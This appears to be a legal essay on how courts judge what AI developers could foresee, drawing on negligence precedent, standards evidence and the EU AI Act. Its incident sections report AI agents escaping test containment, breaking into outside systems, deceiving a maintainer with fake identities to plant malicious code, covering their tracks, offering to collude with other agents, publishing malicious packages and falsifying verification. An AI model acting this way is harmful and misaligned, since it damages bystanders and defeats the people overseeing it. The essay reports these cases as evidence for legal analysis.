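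These rules assume that the seller no longer controls the product. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can warn every user on screen, quickly add a filter, or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update. A plaintiff might not need to rely on a post-sale duty, because the company arguably supplies the model anew in each conversation and should use what it knows by then. A person who has downloaded an open-weight model is more like the owner of the Buick, except that the developer may not know who they are.

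### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had reached the internet by exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's testing environment, including a previously unknown software flaw, Scientific American reported. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". In its review, OpenAI then found more cases of agents breaching their containment in internal tests, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

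In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

After this breach, OpenAI could foresee that one of its agents might enter a computer system without permission and put personal records at risk. If an agent later exposed a hospital's patient files, the hospital's use of different software would matter little. The breach is weaker notice of bodily injury, such as the hypothermia in the example of the household agent. A court might still accept it as notice if it looked at the reason for the safeguard, because both break-ins call for a limit on which systems an agent may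 enter. But a company could learn almost nothing from a breach of a health portal about how its chatbot will talk to a distressed teenager.

Other cases involved smaller harms. Fortune (2026) described agents that made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, leaving links to help one another with tasks. Agents also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, writing one user's access key into a public log in the process. These incidents make it foreseeable that agents will clutter or overload other people's websites and leak credentials. A thief who used a leaked key might cause only financial loss, which negligence law often does not cover.

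OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over DseWiki, a German coding forum to which they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* reports the company's explanation that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". A plaintiff who has to show that earlier incidents resembled a later one could now quote the company's own statement that they were similar, though the similarity may have been a sensible reason not to publish another account of the same problem.

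The date of notice depends on when the company learned of an incident, or should have learned of it, not on when it told the public. The activity on the German forum went back to mid-May, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known of it for weeks before outside researchers published their findings. A plaintiff could argue that a company watching its agents' internet traffic would have noticed thousands of edits much earlier.

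Anthropic's records raise the same issue. In an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic says that one dated from January 2026 but that it found this one only in August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Whether the law would treat Anthropic as knowing about the incident in April, for example, when the evidence was already in its files, depends on how much of its test records a reasonable developer would have reviewed by then. Reviewing them all is a large job. The company later used automated scans to search about 481 million transcripts.

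Developers also had earlier, more general warnings. Ramakrishnan quotes a METR report of May 2026 in which companies said they had seen models circumvent constraints, falsify verification and take "reckless excessive measures" to finish difficult tasks. This gave developers notice that agents might ignore limits to achieve a goal, though not yet that they would attack outsiders, and it was a reason to check what the agents could access.

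### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations. The institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models:

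| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and pressed one to approve the code, using fake identities it had created. When somebody questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

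AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task also made success within the rules seem impossible to the agent, but agents misbehaved even in runs where they had what they needed.

These facts are strong notice to anyone who runs tests. A tester that gives a capable agent a very hard hacking task, open internet access and no live monitoring can now foresee an attack on a bystander. The test also put Anthropic on notice that Mythos 5 may deceive strangers to get malicious code accepted. If a later agent succeeded and the code spread to thousands of computers, the damage would be the kind that the first agent risked causing. It should not matter that an alert maintainer prevented that damage the first time.

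The test gives weaker notice of harm from ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask a model to break into anything. Anthropic might also argue that the agent thought the exercise was fictional. AISI tested this in an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. So a developer can no longer assume that a model will hold back once it learns that its target is real.

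People disagreed about how foreseeable the behaviour had been. AISI wrote that it occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. Willison had the benefit of hindsight, but both facts were available to AISI before the test. A clean record with weaker models is also poor evidence that the next one will be safe, and AISI concedes that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

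Anthropic had seen milder signs of misalignment before its own four incidents. In one of them, a misconfigured test gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model published harmful code on PyPI, a public site where programmers get add-on packages for the Python language. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic says its audits before release did not indicate misalignment this severe. But it had already reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, searched for users' credentials, and that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a business exercise. The company regards the new incidents as more serious cases of known problems.

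That assessment would help a plaintiff, because courts usually require a defendant to have foreseen the kind of harm, not its full extent. The search for credentials looks like a warning sign, comparable to a dog's growl in *Collier*. The price-fixing is less similar to a cyberattack, and Anthropic could reasonably argue that it was no warning of one.

Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a simulation and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave against a real target. Still, a company with these figures has notice about the newer models as well as the old one, and it still has that knowledge after replacing a model.

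### What the injury suits have decided

A complaint contains only what the plaintiff says happened. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss it, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Most AI injury suits have not got beyond this stage, so they have produced many allegations about what developers knew and very few findings.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after spending months talking to Character Technologies' chatbots, and she sued the company and Google. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. The ruling meant that a jury could hold the companies liable if Garcia proved her allegations, but it did not decide whether the chatbots caused the death or whether anyone should have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan notes that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones, so no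 jury will decide those questions.

The family of Adam Raine, another teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had done "thorough testing, including state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that GPT-4o had passed.

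These accounts do not entirely contradict each other, since a company can run good tests in a week. But OpenAI's answer implies that it had anticipated some danger to users' mental health, so the dispute is about how thoroughly it tested for that danger. A jury would need to know whether the tests included long conversations with a distressed teenager, and what counted as a pass. OpenAI has said it had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, which suggests it had none a year earlier.

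The Raine suit can serve as notice in later cases, even though nobody has proved its allegations. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew the boy into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. If those conversations came after August 2025, the family can argue that OpenAI already knew its chatbot might contribute to a teenager's suicide. OpenAI could answer that the Raine suit gave it notice about encouraging a suicidal user, not about discussing philosophy with a boy who had no history of mental illness. The family has the stronger position on notice, because *Jackson* requires less similarity between incidents for that purpose, but it would find it harder to use Raine's death as proof that ChatGPT caused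 Habib's.

Tech Justice Law expects the three suits to join the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a group of California suits that a San Francisco court is handling together. A ruling there on what counts as notice could affect many families.

The Florida State University shooting has led to more than one federal suit. In a widow's case, OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the claims, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI also raised a First Amendment defence, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet. A survivor filed a separate suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

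On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also each filed a case against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that whistleblowers had made OpenAI aware of the dangers. They also cite its admissions about the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

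In these cases, the states are mainly trying to prove that OpenAI misled the public, so they can use evidence of a known danger without linking it to one person's injury. A finding that a safety claim was misleading would not establish that OpenAI should have foreseen a particular death, although the documents supporting that finding could help an injured plaintiff. Florida filed a similar suit in June. In the only notable ruling so far, a federal judge returned that case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

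*Benavides v. Tesla* is the exception because a jury reached a verdict. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the damages was about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*.

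Tesla had public warning of this kind of accident. In 2016 a driver in Florida died when a Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. After investigating, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2017 that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention. The driver's distraction in 2019 was the danger that investigators had described. The verdict does not reveal which evidence persuaded the jury, but the case shows that a user's foreseeable carelessness may reduce a company's share of the blame without removing it.

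Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation, and that the trial court ignored a limit in Florida law. If the second argument succeeds, it would reduce the award but leave the jury's finding of responsibility in place.

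### Predicting the model and predicting the user

Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended a model's dangerously misaligned conduct as impossible to predict or prevent. One reason may be that a company using this defence would have to explain why it released a model it could not predict or control. Ramakrishnan thinks this would invite punitive damages, which courts can award for reckless indifference to other people's safety. The defence would also fit badly with a claim of thorough testing, such as OpenAI's in its answer to the Raine family. Its absence therefore shows that lawyers find it unattractive, but not that developers can predict what their models will do.

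OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University case concerns a person's conduct rather than the model's, so it is not an exception. A developer could know how its chatbot answers questions about guns and still not know which of its users intends to shoot someone. It could also know that a user is in danger but not expect what the model tells them. Test results and earlier incidents are evidence of what a developer could have known about its model, while the best evidence of one user's plans is usually what that user typed.

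If the gunman revealed his plans to ChatGPT, the widow could answer that the conversation gave OpenAI constructive knowledge of them, even if no employee read it. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about suicide, and would not rule out liability where a developer failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected a user's distress. If the gunman revealed nothing, the widow would have to rely on the general risk of violent users. Earlier incidents help more with this second argument, because they show that some users are dangerous but not which ones.

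If a user asked for something harmless and the agent broke into a stranger's system, a developer sued over the break-in cannot blame a criminal user. The developer would have to show either that it took reasonable care or that it could not have anticipated the agent's conduct. The incidents of 2026 have made the second much harder to show.

### Which cases and incidents become public

The lawsuits are a poor guide to how courts will treat notice. The one verdict concerns a car, and the language-model cases have produced no comparable decision. Settlements end some of the cases that might have produced one. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a suit in September 2026 over an Autopilot death. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because it wants to keep documents private, or because a trial would cost more,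 so a settlement is not evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

The published incidents are selective too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR could include only incidents that somebody had described in enough detail, so a company that publishes little will have a shorter list, however its models behave. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

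Calculating a rate from a list of incidents also requires knowing how many times nothing happened. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or about 21%. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. The two figures come from different models, tasks and levels of internet access, so neither gives the chance that an agent will attack someone in ordinary use. They show that such attacks can happen, but a court weighing the cost of a safeguard would need a better estimate of how often they do.

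How much other developers can learn from an incident also depends on whether the company involved publishes it. After the German forum incident, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events. Until companies follow common standards, either voluntarily or because incident-reporting laws require it, a developer may be able to say truthfully that it had never heard of a danger its competitor had already seen.

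## How courts have used technical standards as evidence

A developer accused of missing a danger may argue that it tested as thoroughly as its competitors. In American negligence cases, courts give this argument some weight but do not let an industry set its own legal standard. The leading case, *The T.J. Hooper*, concerns two tugs whose radios did not work.

### What the tugs lacked

In March 1928 the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges north from Virginia when a gale struck off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow sank. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, and the captains of three other tugs testified that they had taken shelter because of these forecasts. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their captains' own radios, and neither worked properly. One captain said he would "quite likely" have sheltered if he had heard the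 forecasts, and the other said he certainly would have.

In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the tugs' owner pointed out that no statute required a radio on this type of vessel. The trial judge, Coxe, held that the owner had a duty to supply one anyway, because radios were almost universal on these tugs. A witness had put the figure at 90%. On appeal, in *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) reached the same result but saw no such custom, because he counted the owners that supplied radios rather than the tugs that carried them. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, and the rest left the matter to their crews.

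Hand thought the owner would have been liable even if no one in the industry had used radios. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Whitney's exercise for economics students, *The T.J. Hooper*, that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. He considered the others in the business "too slack" because a good radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and some of their peers already thought it necessary.

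A plaintiff could use the same reasoning against an AI developer that skipped a test a competitor ran. The argument is strongest for a test that, like the radio, is cheap, reliable and easy to act on. Many capability evaluations are expensive, and the right response to their results is less clear than the right response to a forecast of strong winds, which is to find a harbour.

### Why doctors have had more freedom

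Courts have traditionally let the medical profession set its own standard of care, which Hand said an industry may not do. In a malpractice case, a doctor who followed the profession's usual practice was not negligent. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, identifies two reasons for this. Courts did not want lay jurors to condemn a treatment that most doctors used, and they trusted doctors to put patients' interests above their own income. Arizona's highest court gave the second reason when explaining why doctors could set their own standard and car engineers could not.

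Peters thinks the privilege protects bad medicine. Cancer surgeons were once so sure of the radical mastectomy that they delayed clinical trials of it for decades, while thousands of women had a worthless operation. Custom is also hard to prove, because an expert witness seldom knows what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. By 2000, courts in about 40% of states asked instead what a reasonable doctor would have done. In 2024 the American Law Institute (ALI) approved a new Restatement that defines reasonable care as what similar clinicians regard as competent and lets juries reject a common practice that falls short. But ALI's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) warns doctors that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice.

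Only the first of the two reasons for deference applies well to AI developers. Jurors would find it as hard to judge an elicitation method as a surgical technique. But developers are companies competing to release products, so a court has less reason to assume that their shared practices protect the public.

### A survey of 107 decisions

Hurwitz and Lu looked for patterns in how courts handle standards in technology cases. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", or "feasible alternative design" with the name of a standards body. They read the results and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way.

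Hurwitz and Lu also used AI heavily. They summarised the cases and outlined their analysis, then gave this material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and asked it to find further patterns. It then wrote a first draft of the survey and its application to AI, which they revised. Their checks included asking the model whether it had made anything up, which is a weak safeguard. One footnote cites an *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which seems to be a mixture of two cases that the article cites separately elsewhere. Hurwitz and Lu have published their dataset, so other researchers can check the decisions.

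The paper's main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely enough on its own to establish liability. The exceptions mostly arise where a legislature or regulator has given a standard legal force. The paper does not report how many of the 107 decisions went each way, so "almost never" is an interpretation of the cases rather than a measured rate. The finding is more credible because it agrees with what courts have said since *The T.J. Hooper*.

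Hurwitz and Lu sort the cases partly by what each side wanted the standard to prove. These are some of their examples:

| Purpose | Case | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| To show carelessness or a defect | *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* | Let jurors treat international machine standards as one factor among several |
| To show what the industry knew | *Fillingane v. Siemens* | Held that a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974 |
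| To show that a safer design was feasible | *Sappington v. Skyjack* | Let the plaintiff use a standard issued after the product was made |
| To blame the user | *Whyte v. Stanley Works* | Excluded a hammer standard that jurors might have mistaken for a rule binding the user |
| To show that a claim was false | *Herrera v. Sherrill* | Allowed evidence that a company advertised compliance without testing for it |
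| To avoid punitive damages | *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* | Ruled out punitive damages because the forklift met the relevant standards |

The law professor Gary Marchant expects standards to matter more than this suggests. *Private Standards as Swords and Shields for Autonomous Vehicles* (Avraham, 2026) cites his argument that private technical standards will become "the real baseline for tort law" for self-driving cars, which lack detailed public regulation. The two views are compatible, because a standard can strongly influence jurors who have nothing else to go by, or lawyers negotiating a settlement, even if judges keep telling juries that it is not binding. Reported decisions would show little of that influence.

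*Benavides v. Tesla*, the Autopilot case, shows that a standard can offer a defendant only limited protection. Tesla wanted to cite an engineering society's classification of automated driving, under which its system required constant driver supervision. The plaintiffs tried to exclude the classification, but the judge found no unfair prejudice. The jury still found Tesla partly responsible.

### What was known and what was feasible

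*Fillingane* and *Sappington* each involved a standard that came out too late, and the standard was useful in only one of the cases. A standard published in 1975 does not prove that engineers generally knew its contents in 1974, because most of them may have learned the contents from the publication. But a later standard that describes a more stable machine helps show that the safer design was possible earlier, if manufacturers could have built it with the parts and methods they had then.

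In the example of the household agent, researchers published a test for break-ins a month after the release. Under *Fillingane*, the publication would not by itself prove that developers knew of the danger at the time of release. Under *Sappington*, a later standard requiring agents to ask permission before contacting another device could help the injured father show that this safeguard had been feasible. He would need to prove both knowledge and feasibility for a design-defect claim.

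The distinction is harder to maintain when the later standard describes a test instead of a safeguard. Comment m to the Products Restatement treats a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. Proof that a test was feasible therefore helps to establish constructive knowledge, but jurors could easily treat it as sufficient. Constructive knowledge also requires a reason to run that particular test at that time, since developers could have run thousands of feasible tests before any release. A judge who admits the later standard should make the plaintiff explain why a reasonable developer would have chosen the test it describes.

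### What an expert has to show

An expert witness usually has to explain a technical standard or a test result to the jury. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs such testimony. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
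- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, effective December 2023, clarified that the party offering an expert must establish all of the rule's requirements before the jury hears the testimony, as Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* explains. State courts have their own rules, so Rule 702 will not directly govern the California suits against OpenAI.

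The amendment grew partly out of concern about forensic experts who claimed more than their methods could support. Capra (2024), who advised the committee that drafted it, recalls being convinced that an amendment could help limit overstatement. An expert on AI evaluations could easily make the same mistake. If a model failed 300 trials with plain prompting, an expert can reliably say that it seldom succeeds under those conditions. Telling the jury that the model "cannot" do the task would go beyond what the method supports, and under the fourth requirement a judge should exclude that opinion.

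Hurwitz and Lu found that judges cared more about how experts used a standard than about whether they cited one. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond Corp.*, the court excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards but never applied them. Other courts have admitted experts who cited no standard at all, leaving the jury to decide how much that weakened their evidence. In *Jaycox v. Terex Corp.*, the court let the expert use "equivalent" standards because none covered the exact product. This flexibility will be important in AI cases, where often no standard will cover the behaviour in question. An expert might borrow a method from ordinary software security, but would have to explain why it suits a system that gives different answers to the same question.

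### Where evidence of compliance may be irrelevant

In a negligence case the jury is judging the company's conduct, so the company's compliance with a standard is relevant. A product can be dangerous even if its maker followed every standard, and courts disagree about whether compliance is relevant in a strict-liability case over a product's design. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court excluded evidence of compliance in *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), reasoning that it "diverts attention from the product's attributes" to the manufacturer's conduct.

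California takes a middle position. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), its Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as helping jurors judge whether an alternative design was practical and what it would have cost. Jurors could not treat it as proof that the manufacturer had been careful. Other courts more freely admit evidence that a product complied with standards, as one factor in deciding whether its design was defective.

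A capability evaluation is hard to place in this dispute because it both measures the product and records what the company did. Suppose a developer in Pennsylvania wants to tell a jury that its model helped with an attack in 2% of trials, and that the trials followed a leading industry protocol. The 2% figure describes the model, so the reasoning in *Sullivan* gives little ground for excluding it. The industry's approval of the protocol looks more like the evidence that *Sullivan* excludes. But the jury can hardly judge the 2% figure without hearing how the company obtained it, so a judge might have to admit evidence of the method while excluding the claim that everyone in the industry uses it.

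### Applying the survey to a capability evaluation

Hurwitz and Lu turn their categories into a checklist for new technologies, and most of it carries over to evaluations. One item is who wrote the standard. In *Bhoodai*, the judge trusted an international body's standards partly because the body develops them carefully. In *Fayerweather v. Menard*, evidence about who sat on the committee raised doubts about whether a standard represented its industry. Developers write many AI evaluations themselves, and outside testers often need the developer's permission to publish. A system card is therefore good evidence of what one company did, but much weaker evidence of what the industry expects.

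The evaluation must also address the risk that materialised. A hacking test does not rebut a claim that a chatbot encouraged a delusion. General frameworks for managing AI risk are similarly limited because they describe how a company should organise its work, not how safe a model must be. Hurwitz and Lu imagine a developer of a companion app for young people that followed such a framework without addressing self-harm. Its compliance would be only one of many relevant facts. A standard may also have been written for someone other than the defendant. Several courts have refused to apply workplace safety rules to manufacturers because the rules were written for employers, and a protocol for testing a model before release may be equally unhelpful in judging a hospital that later used the model badly.

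In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy Co.*, the experts analysed later editions of an electrical safety code, and the judge remarked on the lack of evidence about whether the company had complied when it installed its equipment. Dates need more care with AI than with most products, because AI tests and models can both change within months. When Anthropic updated its virology test, the order of two of its models' scores reversed, so an expert who cites a score should identify the versions of both the test and the model.

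The expert must then defend the method, including the choice of tasks, the effort put into elicitation and the scoring. Neither side could safely rely on Anthropic's test of DNA designs, for example, because the company itself distrusts the automatic grader.

### When a company departs from its own policy

Courts in the survey also treated a company's own policies as relevant to reasonable care but not decisive. A company that departs from its own safety practice in a way that increases the risk gives the plaintiff evidence of negligence. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a litigation lawyer, expects plaintiffs to rely heavily on such policies because the United States has no single federal standard of care for AI. Och warns that plaintiffs may present a company's public commitment to best practice as a duty it imposed on itself.

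In *In re Syngenta*, a case about purely financial losses, the court refused to find that a company had taken on a legal duty by adopting an industry policy. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts usually want proof that somebody relied on the commitment or that the commitment increased the risk. The policy is more useful to a plaintiff as evidence of what the company thought was dangerous and which precautions it thought were practical.

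OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy but did not promise a test for it, so the company did not break a specific commitment by releasing the April 2025 update without one. But the guidelines make it hard to argue that sycophancy was an unknown risk. A developer that promises to match its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, and then tests only with plain prompts, would be in a worse position, because a plaintiff could compare the promise with the test records.

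### How one report can help both sides

Suppose the maker of the household agent did run the missing test before release. The agent broke into another device in 12 of 200 trials. The company added a step requiring the customer's permission, ran another 200 trials, saw no break-ins and released the product. An agent later got around the permission step and turned off someone's heating.

The injured customer can use the report to prove actual knowledge, since the company had seen its agent break into devices. The company can use the same report to prove care, since it looked for the danger, added a safeguard and checked that it worked. Both are right, because foreseeing a risk and failing to take reasonable precautions against it are separate questions. The report largely settles whether the company foresaw the risk, so the argument is then about whether its precautions were reasonable.

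It also contains evidence on whether 200 clean trials were enough. If the trials were independent and represented real use, the 95% upper bound on the rate of break-ins is about 1.5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

If customers' agents meet 100,000 blocked tasks a month, the result is consistent with almost 1,500 break-ins a month. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound would have been about 0.1%, or 100 break-ins a month. Automated trials in a simulated network may cost very little, and if so the customer has a good argument that the company stopped too soon. The company could better defend stopping if each trial needed days of an expert's time.

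### What evaluation would need to become a professional standard

A developer that ignores an established test may already risk being found negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Evaluators would need much more to receive the deference courts have given doctors, for whom following accepted practice is normally a complete defence.

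Doctors need a licence, and their regulators can discipline them. Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI engineers have no comparable licensed, self-regulating profession, and in the cases they surveyed they found little sign of courts deferring to professional standards as they do in malpractice cases. A licensing scheme for evaluators might help, particularly if it protected them from losing access to models after an unwelcome finding, since outside testers such as METR and SecureBio currently rely on developers for that access.

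The tests would also have to become more stable. Courts give weight to custom largely because it reflects long experience, including experience of accidents, and AI standards are appearing before much of that experience exists. Evaluators would need to agree on how much elicitation each kind of risk requires and what a report must disclose, and they would need evidence that their results predict what happens outside the test. OpenAI's comparison of misbehaviour rates in simulation and after release is a good example of such evidence for ordinary use. For biological weapons, the trial with novices showed that scores on written tests may be poor predictors of success in a laboratory.

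The new malpractice Restatement suggests a more realistic aim than deference to custom. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so their common practice may reflect little more than shared commercial pressure. A court could instead ask what testing competent evaluators would consider acceptable for that kind of model. This would protect a developer that used a sound new method before its rivals did, but not one that used an obsolete method because everyone else still did.

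Litigation may make testing more uniform, as it did with X-rays. Hurwitz and Lu recount that American courts began admitting X-ray images in the late 1890s, over doctors' objections that jurors would misread them, and required experts to explain the images. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, even if mainly to protect themselves, and the practice became standard. AI developers have the same reason to keep good evaluation records, and as more of them do, a company without such records will find it harder to explain why it has none.

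## Laws and proposals that give testing a legal effect

A legislature can decide how much testing a developer must do instead of leaving the question to judges and juries. It can do this in four main ways: a direct duty to test, negligence per se, a rebuttable presumption and a safe harbour. These differ mostly in who has to prove what. In an ordinary negligence case the injured person must prove carelessness, so the developer wins if the evidence about its testing is evenly balanced.

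### How a statute changes what each side has to prove

Suppose a state required companies to test household agents on a simulated network before release, and the company whose agent turned off the heating had skipped the test. The simplest statute would let a public official fine anyone who violated the requirement. It would not change the burden of proof in the injured father's suit unless it also gave him a private right of action, a right to sue under the statute. He would then have to prove the violation and the harm it caused, but not that a reasonable company would have run the test.

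Courts can reach a similar result through negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when a car hit the buggy he was driving at night without the lights that New York law required. Judge Cardozo held that driving without them was negligence in itself, not just evidence of it. Under section 14 of the Third Restatement, the rule applies only if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep off a ship whose owner had not installed the animal pens that a statute required. The plaintiff lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. The violation must also have caused the injury, so the father would still need to show that the test would have led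 the company to prevent the break-in.

States apply the rule with different force. In New York, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence in itself. California's Evidence Code creates a presumption of negligence, which a company can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Illinois courts treat the violation as prima facie evidence of negligence, which a jury can weigh against evidence of care. Obeying a statute has less effect than breaking one, because legislatures usually set minimum requirements and a reasonable company may need to do more.

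A legislature can also write its own rebuttable presumption, under which proof of one fact (such as a missing test) makes the court assume another (such as carelessness) unless the other side rebuts it. Some presumptions disappear once the developer produces any credible evidence. Others shift the burden of proof to the developer, who then loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The difference would decide a case in which nobody can reconstruct what a skipped test would have shown.

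A safe harbour works in the developer's favour. An Ohio law of 2018 gives a business a defence to tort claims that poor security caused a data breach, if the business proves that its cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Under a weaker safe harbour, a court would only presume that the company was careful, and the injured person could rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that the company's tests were out of date.

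### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act imposes a direct duty to test the most capable models. Article 3 also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Because the definition repeats the words "reasonably foreseeable", it leaves open how likely the misuse must be and how specifically to describe it. The term matters mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, whose providers will have to assess the risks of such misuse once the rules for those systems apply.

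A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act regulates these models largely by their capabilities. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model is classed as "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act's definition of systemic risk also covers "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety and society.

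Article 55 has applied to providers of these models since August 2025. They must evaluate each model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. In product liability, manufacturers cite the state of the art as a defence, but under Article 55 it is the standard that testing must meet. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

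The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives these duties more detail. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. That chapter covers three matters that would be important in a dispute about foreseeability:

- **Risk identification.** Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, using sources that include incidents and near misses involving similar models, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.
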